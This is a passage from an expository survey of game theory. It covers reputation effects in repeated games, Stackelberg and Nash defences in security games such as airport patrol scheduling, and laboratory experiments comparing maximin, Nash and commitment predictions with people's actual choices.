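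If followers choose S as long as the leader has always chosen S, and C forever after he first chooses C, then choosing C gains him 1 now but loses him 1 in every later round. He does no better by switching to C if δ is at least 1/2, so he can get 5 every round in equilibrium. But it is also an equilibrium for everyone to choose C in every round, which gives him only 4. Manea's *Reputation* cites a 1988 theorem by Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, which implies that a very patient leader could get any average payoff between these two. Repetition therefore makes the leader's favourite outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it.

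Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved that a small doubt about the leader removes the bad equilibria. If the followers think there is some chance that he is a type who always plays his best pure commitment (here S), then his payoff in every Nash equilibrium has a lower bound that approaches his payoff from that commitment as δ approaches 1.

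To see why, suppose this chance is 1% at first and an ordinary leader chooses S every round. A follower chooses C only if she thinks the probability of S in her round is at most 1/2. A committed leader would choose S for certain. By Bayes' rule, each time a follower chooses C and the leader chooses S, the next follower's estimate of the chance that he is committed therefore at least doubles. Six doublings raise it from 1% to 64%, after which every follower chooses S, so at most six followers will ever choose C. If the initial chance were one in a million, at most 19 would.

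The leader gets at least 3 in those six rounds and 5 in all the others. Even if the six bad rounds come first, his average payoff is at least

3(1 − δ⁶) + 5δ⁶,

which is 4.88 if δ = 0.99 but only 4.06 if δ = 0.9. He can get this much simply by imitating the committed type, so no equilibrium can give him less. As Dekel and Farrell (1990) explain, the followers only have to think that such a type might exist.

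Besides patience, the result requires several other conditions, including that each follower plays a best response to what she expects in the current round. A buyer who will deal with the company again might cheat today, even at a loss, to try to discourage later inspections. Celentani, Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1996) study how far a patient player can exploit a reputation against an opponent who is less patient but still cares about the future.

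The game also has to last long enough for the doubters to run out, and *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that it may not. For example, a successful currency attack could topple a central bank trying to build a reputation for resisting them.

Followers must also be able to learn from past play. If customers don't buy from the internet provider, they never see whether its quality would have been high. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result must be modified when the players don't move simultaneously, because followers may then be unable to tell different strategies apart.

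In the inspection game, the best commitment is mixed, and a buyer can't see an inspection rate in a single round. *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992) shows that in generic games, a very patient leader gets almost as much as he could by publicly committing to any strategy, including a mixed one, if followers can identify his strategy statistically from the outcomes they observe. If buyers learn about every inspection, they will eventually be able to tell that the company inspects 11% of them. But if they hear only about the cheats the company catches, and everyone complies, the record is the same whether the company inspects 11% of buyers or none, so it can't build a reputation this way.

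### Guarding targets when the attacker may not be watching

Reputation helps a leader whose followers can study its past behavior. In security, the defender often doesn't know whether the attacker has studied the patrols. Since 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport have scheduled road checkpoints and dog patrols with a program called ARMOR, which treats the defender as a Stackelberg leader. But an attacker may not bother to watch the patrols, or may be unable to if the officers are undercover. In either case, the players are effectively moving simultaneously.

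In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues asked which strategy the defender should use. In their model, the attacker chooses one target, and the defender has a limited number of patrols. Guarding a target always makes an attack on it better for the defender and worse for the attacker, by amounts that can differ between players and targets.

In one of their games, a single patrol can guard one of three targets. The attacker gets 1 for attacking an unguarded target and 0 for attacking a guarded one. The defender gets 0 if the attacked target is unguarded, and otherwise 1, 2 or 3, depending on the target.

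| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender's payoff if he catches the attacker** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Maximin defence** | 6/11 | 3/11 | 2/11 |
| **Nash defence** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Attack probabilities in the Nash equilibrium** | 6/11 | 3/11 | 2/11 |
| **Best commitment** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The maximin defence guarantees the defender 6/11, which is also his Nash payoff. As leader he can get almost 1 by guarding target 3 slightly less than a third of the time, so that attacking it is the attacker's only best response. If he guards it exactly a third of the time, she is indifferent, and one of her other replies would give him a much lower payoff, as Bulinski and colleagues found for optimal mixed commitments in general. So the Nash defence and the best commitment are the same, even though their payoffs differ.

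### Why a Stackelberg defence is usually also a Nash defence

Korzhyk and colleagues first prove that the defender's Nash strategies in any security game are exactly his minimax strategies, which hold the attacker's best payoff as low as possible. Replacing the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's makes the game zero-sum. The defender's benefit from guarding a target a little more often is the probability that it is attacked multiplied by what guarding it is worth to him. We can therefore adjust the attack probabilities to offset the change in his payoffs, so that he still ranks his defences in the same order. In the example, multiplying the attack probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 by 1, 2 and 3 gives three equal numbers, which rescale to 1/3 each.

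A defence is therefore part of a Nash equilibrium in the original game if and only if it is part of one in the zero-sum game. In zero-sum games, equilibrium strategies are minimax strategies and are interchangeable, so the defender's equilibrium strategies here are too. A defender who picks a strategy from one equilibrium doesn't have to worry, as the drivers in Chicken do, that the other player is playing a different equilibrium. The attacker gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, but the defender may not. In one example, the defender always guards the same target, and his payoff is 1 or 2/3 depending on how an indifferent attacker chooses between two targets.

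For the best commitment to be a minimax strategy too, a patrol that can guard a set of targets must also be able to guard any subset of it. Suppose the best commitment gave the attacker more than her minimax payoff. Because patrols can guard subsets, the defender could start from a minimax defence and reduce the guard on the targets she likes best under that commitment, until attacking them was only just better than attacking the others. She would still choose among the same targets, but the defender would be guarding them more than under the original commitment, so his payoff would be higher and the original commitment could not have been the best.

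When the condition holds, the defender can use the best commitment whether or not the attacker is watching. It is optimal if she is watching, and a best response if she isn't and plays her equilibrium strategy. The condition holds at the Los Angeles airport, where each patrol guards one target at a time. Games of this kind usually have only one minimax defence, so all the defender's Nash and Stackelberg strategies are the same.

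Korzhyk and colleagues also model an attacker who has some chance of seeing the defender's probabilities. If the defender's best commitment is also a Nash strategy, it is an equilibrium strategy whatever that chance is.

### Where the equivalence fails

The condition can fail for air marshals, who have to fly complete tours and return to where they started. In the next game, one patrol can guard either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, but not just one target in a pair. The defender's payoff comes first:

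| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Guarded** | 10, 2 | −2, 3 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Unguarded** | 9, 5 | −3, 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

The defender wants the attacker to choose target 1. If he guards targets 1 and 2 together half the time, she gets 3.5 from attacking either one, and he gets 9.5 if she chooses target 1. If he guards them more often, she prefers target 2. But if she isn't watching, his probabilities can't influence her choice. She never attacks targets 3 or 4, so he always guards targets 1 and 2, she attacks target 2, and he gets −2. The best commitment is therefore not part of any Nash equilibrium.

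If the patrol could also guard target 2 alone, the defender would always guard target 2 and guard target 1 as well two-thirds of the time. This would earn him 9⅔ against a watching attacker who breaks ties in his favour, and would also be a Nash defence. In principle, marshals could do something similar by flying as ordinary passengers on some flights, but attackers would have to believe that those marshals wouldn't intervene in a hijacking.

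The equivalence can also fail if the attacker can hit several targets at once, even when each patrol guards a single target. Suppose she attacks two of three targets and the defender has one patrol. If she attacks target 1, he loses 11 if it is unguarded and 10 if it is guarded, and she gets 3 or 1. If she attacks either of the others, he loses 3 if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded, and she gets 2 or 0. As leader, he guards target 1 two-thirds of the time so that she attacks the other two, and he expects to lose 5. In simultaneous play, she always attacks target 1. Guarding it would reduce his loss by only 1, so he splits his patrol between the other targets and expects to lose 12.5.

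To find out how common such cases are, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each combination of settings. With one attack and schedules of two or three targets, the Stackelberg defence failed to be a Nash defence in fewer than 6% of games, and in none once there were enough schedules. With two or three attacks, it failed much more often. The results are reassuring for the air marshals, who mostly fly pairs of flights and have many schedules. But the payoffs were random, so the results may not carry over to real targets, which may be worth more to both sides for the same reasons.

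### Seeing the odds or seeing the sensors

So far, the attacker has seen either the defender's probabilities or nothing, but she might also see exactly what the defender has done. Lin and colleagues (2026) compare all three cases on networks where a defender places sensors along the connections and an attacker chooses routes to one or more targets.

In their simplest example, two separate routes lead to two targets, and the defender has one perfect sensor. Each undetected attack gives the defender −1 and the attacker 3, and each detected one gives 1 and −1. If the attacker can see the sensor, she uses only the other route, and the payoffs are (−1, 3). If she knows only that the defender tossed a coin to place it, attacking on each route gives her 1 on average, so she uses both and the expected payoffs are (0, 2). The mixed Nash equilibrium gives the same payoffs. So the defender loses nothing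 if the attacker learns his probabilities, but loses 1 if she learns the result of the coin toss.

As in other games with strong tie-breaking, the defender never gets less as leader than in a Nash equilibrium. Whether the attacker also gains depends on the payoffs. She gets at least her Nash payoff if she can use only one route, or if the ratio of the defender's gain from detection to the attacker's loss is the same at every target. For the equal-ratio case, Lin and colleagues give an upper limit on each player's gain.

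They also show that a defender whose sensors are visible can be tempted to move them after the attacker has chosen her routes. In three small test networks, doing so would have raised his payoff by 8, 5 and 8.

Hiding the sensors also makes the attacker's problem harder. She can find her best route quickly with a standard shortest-path method if she can see the sensors, but finding it is NP-hard if she knows only the probabilities of the possible arrangements. In 3,000 tests on small networks, she would have found her best route only 53.8% of the time by considering just the routes that were best against one of those arrangements. The defender therefore may not be able to rely on her playing a best response.

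## What do people choose in experiments?

Economists test the three solutions by paying people, usually students, to play games whose tables both players can see. The tables list amounts of money, which need not match the players' payoffs. A follower who gives up money to hurt a greedy leader may still be playing a best response given her true payoffs, which the experimenter can't observe. Most experimenters treat the money as the payoff and measure how far people depart from the solutions of that game.

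### Safe play against equilibrium play

Unprofitable games are good for comparing maximin with Nash, because a maximin strategy guarantees a player as much as they would get in the Nash equilibrium. Morgan and Sefton used two such games, one with a riskier equilibrium strategy than the other. Critics of Nash equilibrium had correctly predicted that people wouldn't follow it in these games, but they were wrong that people would play maximin instead. Subjects remained divided until the end of the experiment, and how well each solution matched their choices depended on how risky the equilibrium strategy was.

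When two people play each other and miss an equilibrium, it is hard to tell whether they are unwilling to stay in it or never reach it. Shachat and Swarthout (2008), in *How do people play against Nash opponents in games*, separated these explanations by replacing one player with a computer. Half of their 60 undergraduate subjects played the game in which each player can take 1 for certain or gamble on getting 2 or 0. They played 200 rounds, and a payoff of 1 was worth 10 cents. After 23 rounds against another student, each subject unknowingly faced a computer that played the equilibrium strategy, a fair coin toss.

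A maximin player would never gamble, but in the last 100 rounds the row players gambled 46% of the time and the column players 28%. Of the 30 subjects, 16 gambled significantly less than half the time. Shachat and colleagues later estimated how the same subjects switched between strategies. In one role, the share using the coin-toss strategy rose from under 60% to over 80%, while players in the other role were mostly divided between the coin-toss strategy and playing safe.

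The subjects had no financial reason to prefer any of these strategies, since both actions earn 1 on average when a coin toss decides the other player's action. The experiment therefore shows that people can depart from an equilibrium when doing so costs them nothing. Their preference for safety may be simple dislike of risk, and the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would have accepted a lower average payoff for it.

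The other 30 subjects played a zero-sum game in which both players choose Left two-thirds of the time under all three solutions. The row player wins 1 if both choose Left, 2 if both choose Right and nothing otherwise. The row players chose Left 59% of the time and the column players 41%. So people can depart from the predicted mixture even when it is the same under all three solutions.

### When only your own payoff changes

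The indifference rule implies that a player's equilibrium probabilities don't depend on that player's own payoffs. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published a simple test of this in 2001. University of Virginia undergraduates played the following game once, for cents:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 80, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In two other versions, Goeree and Holt changed only the row player's payoff from Top and Left, to 320 or to 44. The table shows how often the row player should choose Top and the column player Left, and how often they did:

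| Row player's payoff from Top and Left | Maximin: Top, Left | Nash: Top, Left | Observed: Top, Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **80** | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 48%, 48% |
| **320** | 12.5%, 50% | 50%, 12.5% | 96%, 16% |
| **44** | 91%, 50% | 50%, 91% | 8%, 80% |

With equal payoffs, the Nash prediction fits people's choices very well. With unequal payoffs, nearly every row player went for the larger prize, although the Nash prediction for the row player depends only on the column player's payoffs, which hadn't changed. The column players seem to have expected this and mostly avoided Left when it could give the row player 320, so their choices were close to the Nash prediction even though the row players' were not.

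Maximin predicts these choices less well than Nash does. A row player who follows maximin chooses Top less often when the prize rises to 320, because playing Top occasionally is then enough to protect him against Left. The real row players chose Top more often when the prize rose.

In these games, each player's best commitment is the equilibrium mixture or one very close to it. In the 320 version, a row player who publicly committed to choosing Top slightly less than half the time would get almost 180, because the column player would reply with Left. The experiment doesn't test this, because neither player could commit.

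Each subject made one choice per version, so these results describe how people play each version the first time. Someone who regards an equilibrium as the steady state of a population would want to see what people choose after long experience.

### Twelve games, two hundred rounds each

In *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, Selten and Chmura (2008) had 864 students at the University of Bonn each play one of 12 games for 200 rounds. The students met at random within groups of four row players and four column players. They saw their opponent's choice and payoff after every round and earned 1.6 euro cents per point, or about €24 in total.

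In six games the payoffs added up to a constant. Selten and Chmura made the other six by adding a number to the row player's payoffs in one column and to the column player's payoffs in one row. The two games in each pair are therefore strategically equivalent and have the same equilibrium. In the first pair, the number is 4:

| | Constant sum: Left | Constant sum: Right | General sum: Left | General sum: Right |
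|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 10, 8 | 0, 18 | 10, 12 | 4, 22 |
| **Down** | 9, 9 | 10, 8 | 9, 9 | 14, 8 |

The predictions and the observed choices were:

| | Constant sum: Up | Constant sum: Left | General sum: Up | General sum: Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximin** | 9% | 91% | 45% | 100% |
| **Nash** | 9% | 91% | 9% | 91% |
| **Observed** | 8% | 69% | 14% | 56% |

The row players were close to equilibrium in both games, and within 8 percentage points of it in all 12 games. The column players chose Left less often than predicted in every game, by 3 to 35 percentage points. Experience therefore didn't bring them to equilibrium. They also behaved differently in two games that have the same equilibrium.

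Given the observed choices in the general-sum game, the column player's expected payoff is about 9.4 from Left and 10.0 from Right, so choosing Left costs less than a euro cent. The difference is much larger for the row player, who expects 7.4 from Up and 11.2 from Down, yet row players still chose Up one time in seven. They may have been generous, since Up gives the column player at least 3 more than Down does, and subjects in a pilot experiment with a similar game often reported that they had tried to cooperate. Selten and Chmura used so many constant-sum games because these leave no room for cooperation.

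They compared Nash equilibrium with four alternatives. The first is quantal response equilibrium, which allows for mistakes. In the second, players respond to a sample of seven of the opponent's actions, and in the third, to a sample of six payoffs from each of their own actions. The fourth is Selten's own *impulse balance equilibrium*, in which players look back at what they could have earned and measure losses from their pure-strategy maximin payoff, the highest payoff that a pure strategy guarantees.

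In the general-sum game, the row player can secure 9 by choosing Down. If he chooses Up and gets 4 when Down would have given him 14, he has missed 10. Of this, 5 is a loss below his secure payoff and counts twice, so his impulse to switch to Down is 15. If he chooses Down and gets 9 when Up would have given him 10, his impulse to switch to Up is 1. The column player's impulses work the same way. The players are in balance when each player's expected impulses in the two directions are equal, which happens if the row player chooses Up 10% of the time and the column player chooses Left 63% of the time. These frequencies are closer to the data than those predicted by maximin or Nash. But the theory predicts that the column player chooses Left 58% of the time in the constant-sum game, so it wrongly predicts that people choose Left more often in the general-sum game.

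Selten and Chmura ranked impulse balance first of the five theories and Nash last. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011) found errors in their calculations. After correction, Nash was still clearly the worst, but the other four did about equally well. Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) admitted the errors but called a complete tie an exaggeration. By their tests, quantal response never did significantly better than the other three non-Nash theories and sometimes did worse. Impulse balance did better than the two sampling theories in the general-sum games and worse in the constant-sum games.

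Researchers disagree about which alternative is best, but Nash equilibrium fit the data worse than all four in both kinds of game. Three of the alternatives had an advantage because each had a parameter that the researchers fitted or chose after seeing some data. Impulse balance, the fourth, had no such parameter.

### The Traveler's Dilemma

Maximin and Nash both tell the two travellers to name the lowest number, whatever the penalty for naming the higher one. In 1999, Monica Capra, Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Holt tested whether the penalty matters. University of Virginia students named claims between 80 and 200 cents, with penalties and rewards from 5 to 80 cents, and met a new partner in each of ten rounds. The observed claims are averages from the last five rounds:

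| Penalty and reward | Maximin and Nash claim | Best claim if all the other's claims are equally likely | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 80 | 190 | 195 |
| **10** | 80 | 180 | 186 |
| **20** | 80 | 160 | 119 |
| **25** | 80 | 150 | 138 |
| **50** | 80 | 100 | 85 |
| **80** | 80 | 80 | 81 |

Claims were close to the maximum when the penalty was small and close to the minimum when it was large. The third column gives the best claim for a traveller who has no idea what the other will do. If she raises her claim by 1 cent, she gains 1 cent whenever the other's claim is higher still, but loses about twice the penalty if the other named the amount she has just passed. The two effects balance when the number of possible higher claims is twice the penalty. Her best claim is therefore about 200 minus twice the penalty, or 80, the minimum, if the result is lower than that.

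Vecon Lab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* (2014), a page for teachers who run the experiment in class, gives the same summary. Claims depend on the penalty even when subjects play only once and so can't learn from earlier rounds. In a one-round game that Goeree and Holt ran with claims from 180 to 300, about 80% of subjects claimed 180 when the penalty was 180, and about the same share claimed 300 when it was 5.

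Leonardos and Melolidakis recommend the commitment solution partly because it is close to what people do. It is close when the penalty is 2. With a penalty of 80 in Capra and colleagues' game, a leader who committed to 200 would still get 119, because the follower would name 199, but people who named their claims simultaneously ended up near 80. The resemblance therefore seems to depend on the small penalty, and is weak evidence that the travellers think like leaders.

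In *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becchetti, Basu and Stanca changed each player's penalty and reward separately, so the two players could face unequal penalties. When both penalties rose, the change in a player's own penalty accounted for the whole effect on that player's claims. A traveller who thinks the other is equally likely to make any claim would behave this way, because only her own penalty affects her calculation. However, when a player's own penalty was low, a higher penalty for the other player also lowered that player's claims, so some people apparently thought about how the other would react.

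Even game theorists, who should be able to work out the equilibrium, rarely chose it in one experiment. Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005), in *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, put the original game to members of the Game Theory Society. Each of the 51 entrants submitted a strategy and their belief about the average strategy of the others, and one entrant drawn at random won $20 times their average payoff. Of the 45 who named a single number, three chose the equilibrium of 2, ten chose 100 and 23 chose a number from 95 to 99. Very few expected others to play the equilibrium.

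Most of these experts surely knew the equilibrium. If you expect the others to name numbers in the nineties, naming 2 gets you 4 and naming 96 gets you more than 90, so the high claims could be best responses to accurate beliefs. Claims of 100 are harder to explain this way, because 100 is strictly dominated. Becker and colleagues suggest treating the game as one of incomplete information, in which players don't know what kind of opponent they face.

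### Do leaders gain what theory promises?

In 2001, Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann compared Cournot and Stackelberg markets in Berlin. Two students acted as firms with a unit cost of 6 each, and the price was 30 minus their total output. In one kind of market they chose simultaneously, and in the other the follower saw the leader's output first. A payoff table showed each firm's profit for every pair of outputs from 3 to 15. The average outputs when partners changed every round were:

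| | Leader (or first firm) | Follower (or second firm) |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted, simultaneous** | 8 | 8 |
| **Observed, simultaneous** | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| **Predicted, sequential** | 12 | 6 |
| **Observed, sequential** | 10.2 | 8.3 |

Maximin did not predict what people chose in either market. A firm following it would produce only 4 or 5, in case its rival produced 15. When the firms chose simultaneously, the Nash prediction was almost exactly right.

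In the sequential markets, leaders produced more than in the Cournot equilibrium, but followers didn't cut their output to the best response, which is 6.9 when the leader produces the average of 10.2. At the observed averages, the leader earns about 56, less than the 64 each firm earns in the Cournot equilibrium and the 72 predicted for a Stackelberg leader. Total output was higher than in the Cournot markets, so buyers were better off. When the same two students stayed together, competition was weaker in both kinds of market.

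To see why a leader might hold back, suppose he produces 12. If the follower produces 6, he gets 72 and she gets 36. If she produces 8, he gets 48 and she gets 32, so she gives up 4 to take 24 from him. A few followers willing to do this are enough to make the best commitment a poor choice.

The firms in this experiment had equal costs, so it doesn't show what happens when one player starts in a stronger position. A follower might accept a small share more readily from a low-cost firm that would have had most of the market anyway, or she might resent it just as much.

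### Attackers facing a randomised defence

Followers may also misjudge a mixed commitment. In 2010, James Pita, Milind Tambe and colleagues tested defences on 218 people who played 2,960 games modelled on security at Los Angeles International Airport. Acting as attackers, the subjects chose one of eight gates, some of them guarded according to probabilities that a computer had set. They had either no observations of the guards' past behaviour, a few, 20 or an unlimited number.

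Pita and colleagues compared six defences: the best commitment against a perfectly rational attacker, a maximin defence, a uniform one and three that allowed for human error. These three allowed for near-best replies (*robustness*), as in the robust Stackelberg equilibrium, for *anchoring*, or for both. Anchoring occurs when people who have seen little of the guards start by assuming that every gate is equally likely to be guarded and adjust too little, as they tend to do. To allow for it, the defender plans against an estimate between equal probabilities and the true ones. The defence that allowed for both earned significantly more than the others.

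The result confirms that the theoretical optimum is risky against real people, because it leaves the attacker nearly indifferent between several gates. It is weaker evidence of how people would lead, because a computer made the commitment. The attackers in the experiment also lost very little if they failed, so they had much less reason to study the defence than a real attacker would.

### Why do people depart from the solutions?

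*Quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, keeps the idea that each player responds to what the other really does but allows the responses to be noisy. In the usual version, the probability of an action is proportional to

e^(λ × expected payoff),

where λ measures precision. If λ is 0, people choose at random. As λ grows, they make fewer mistakes, and the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium. An action's payoff now affects how often its owner chooses it, so the indifference rule no longer holds.

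In Goeree and Holt's 320 game, the noise model with λ = 0.03 per US cent of payoff gives Top 85% of the time and Left 30% of the time. It correctly predicts that the large prize draws the row player to Top. But no value of λ makes the row player choose Top much more than 85% of the time, and 96% of row players chose it. The model also predicts that claims in the Traveler's Dilemma fall as the penalty rises, because claiming too much then loses more money.

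Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, added risk aversion to quantal response and found that this fits data from a variety of such games very well. Their estimates of risk aversion were stable across games and close to those from auctions and lottery choices, so it is less likely that they just adjusted the theory to fit the data. However, risk aversion can't explain the 96%, because it makes a prize of 320 less attractive.

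The precision λ is less stable. Selten and colleagues point out that the estimates in Brunner, Camerer and Goeree's comment ranged from 0 to 3.62, depending on the data. If we have to see people play a game before we can choose λ, the theory is better at describing their behaviour than at predicting it.

A second explanation is that people think only a few steps ahead. In *level-k* models, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player plays a best response to level 0, a level-2 player plays a best response to level 1, and so on. In the 320 game, a level-1 row player expects 180 from Top and 60 from Bottom, so chooses Top. A level-2 column player expects this and chooses Right. A row player has to reason one step further to choose Bottom, and only 4% did. The third column of the Traveler's Dilemma table describes a level-1 traveller. This explanation fits first choices well, but after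 200 rounds of feedback, Selten and Chmura's subjects did not need to guess what their opponents would do.

Ability to reason seems to play some part. Baader and Vostroknutov (2017), in *Interaction of Reasoning Ability and Distributional Preferences in a Social Dilemma*, measured the reasoning ability and fairness preferences of people who played the Traveler's Dilemma. Subjects with low reasoning ability chose numbers away from the equilibrium. Economics students reasoned better and cared more about the players' total payoff, while other students cared more about whoever received less. (They call the second preference "maximin", but it concerns how money is shared, not how to guard against an opponent.) A high claim can therefore come from poor reasoning or from a wish to make both travellers better off, and we can't tell which from the claim alone.

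Fairness is the most natural explanation for why Stackelberg followers gave up profit to reduce the leader's, but it fits other results badly. For example, the row players who chose Top in the 320 game were aiming for the most unequal outcome in the table.

In 2025, Jian-Qiao Zhu, Joshua Peterson, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Griffiths compared such theories on a much larger scale, using more than 90,000 choices in over 2,400 computer-generated two-player games, all from people playing a game for the first time. A neural network trained on these choices predicted behaviour better than the leading theories did, so the theories were missing regularities. Zhu and colleagues then built an interpretable version and found that the precision of people's choices and their ability to anticipate others both depended on how complicated the payoff table was. A single value of λ or a fixed number of reasoning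 steps therefore can't describe the same person in every game.
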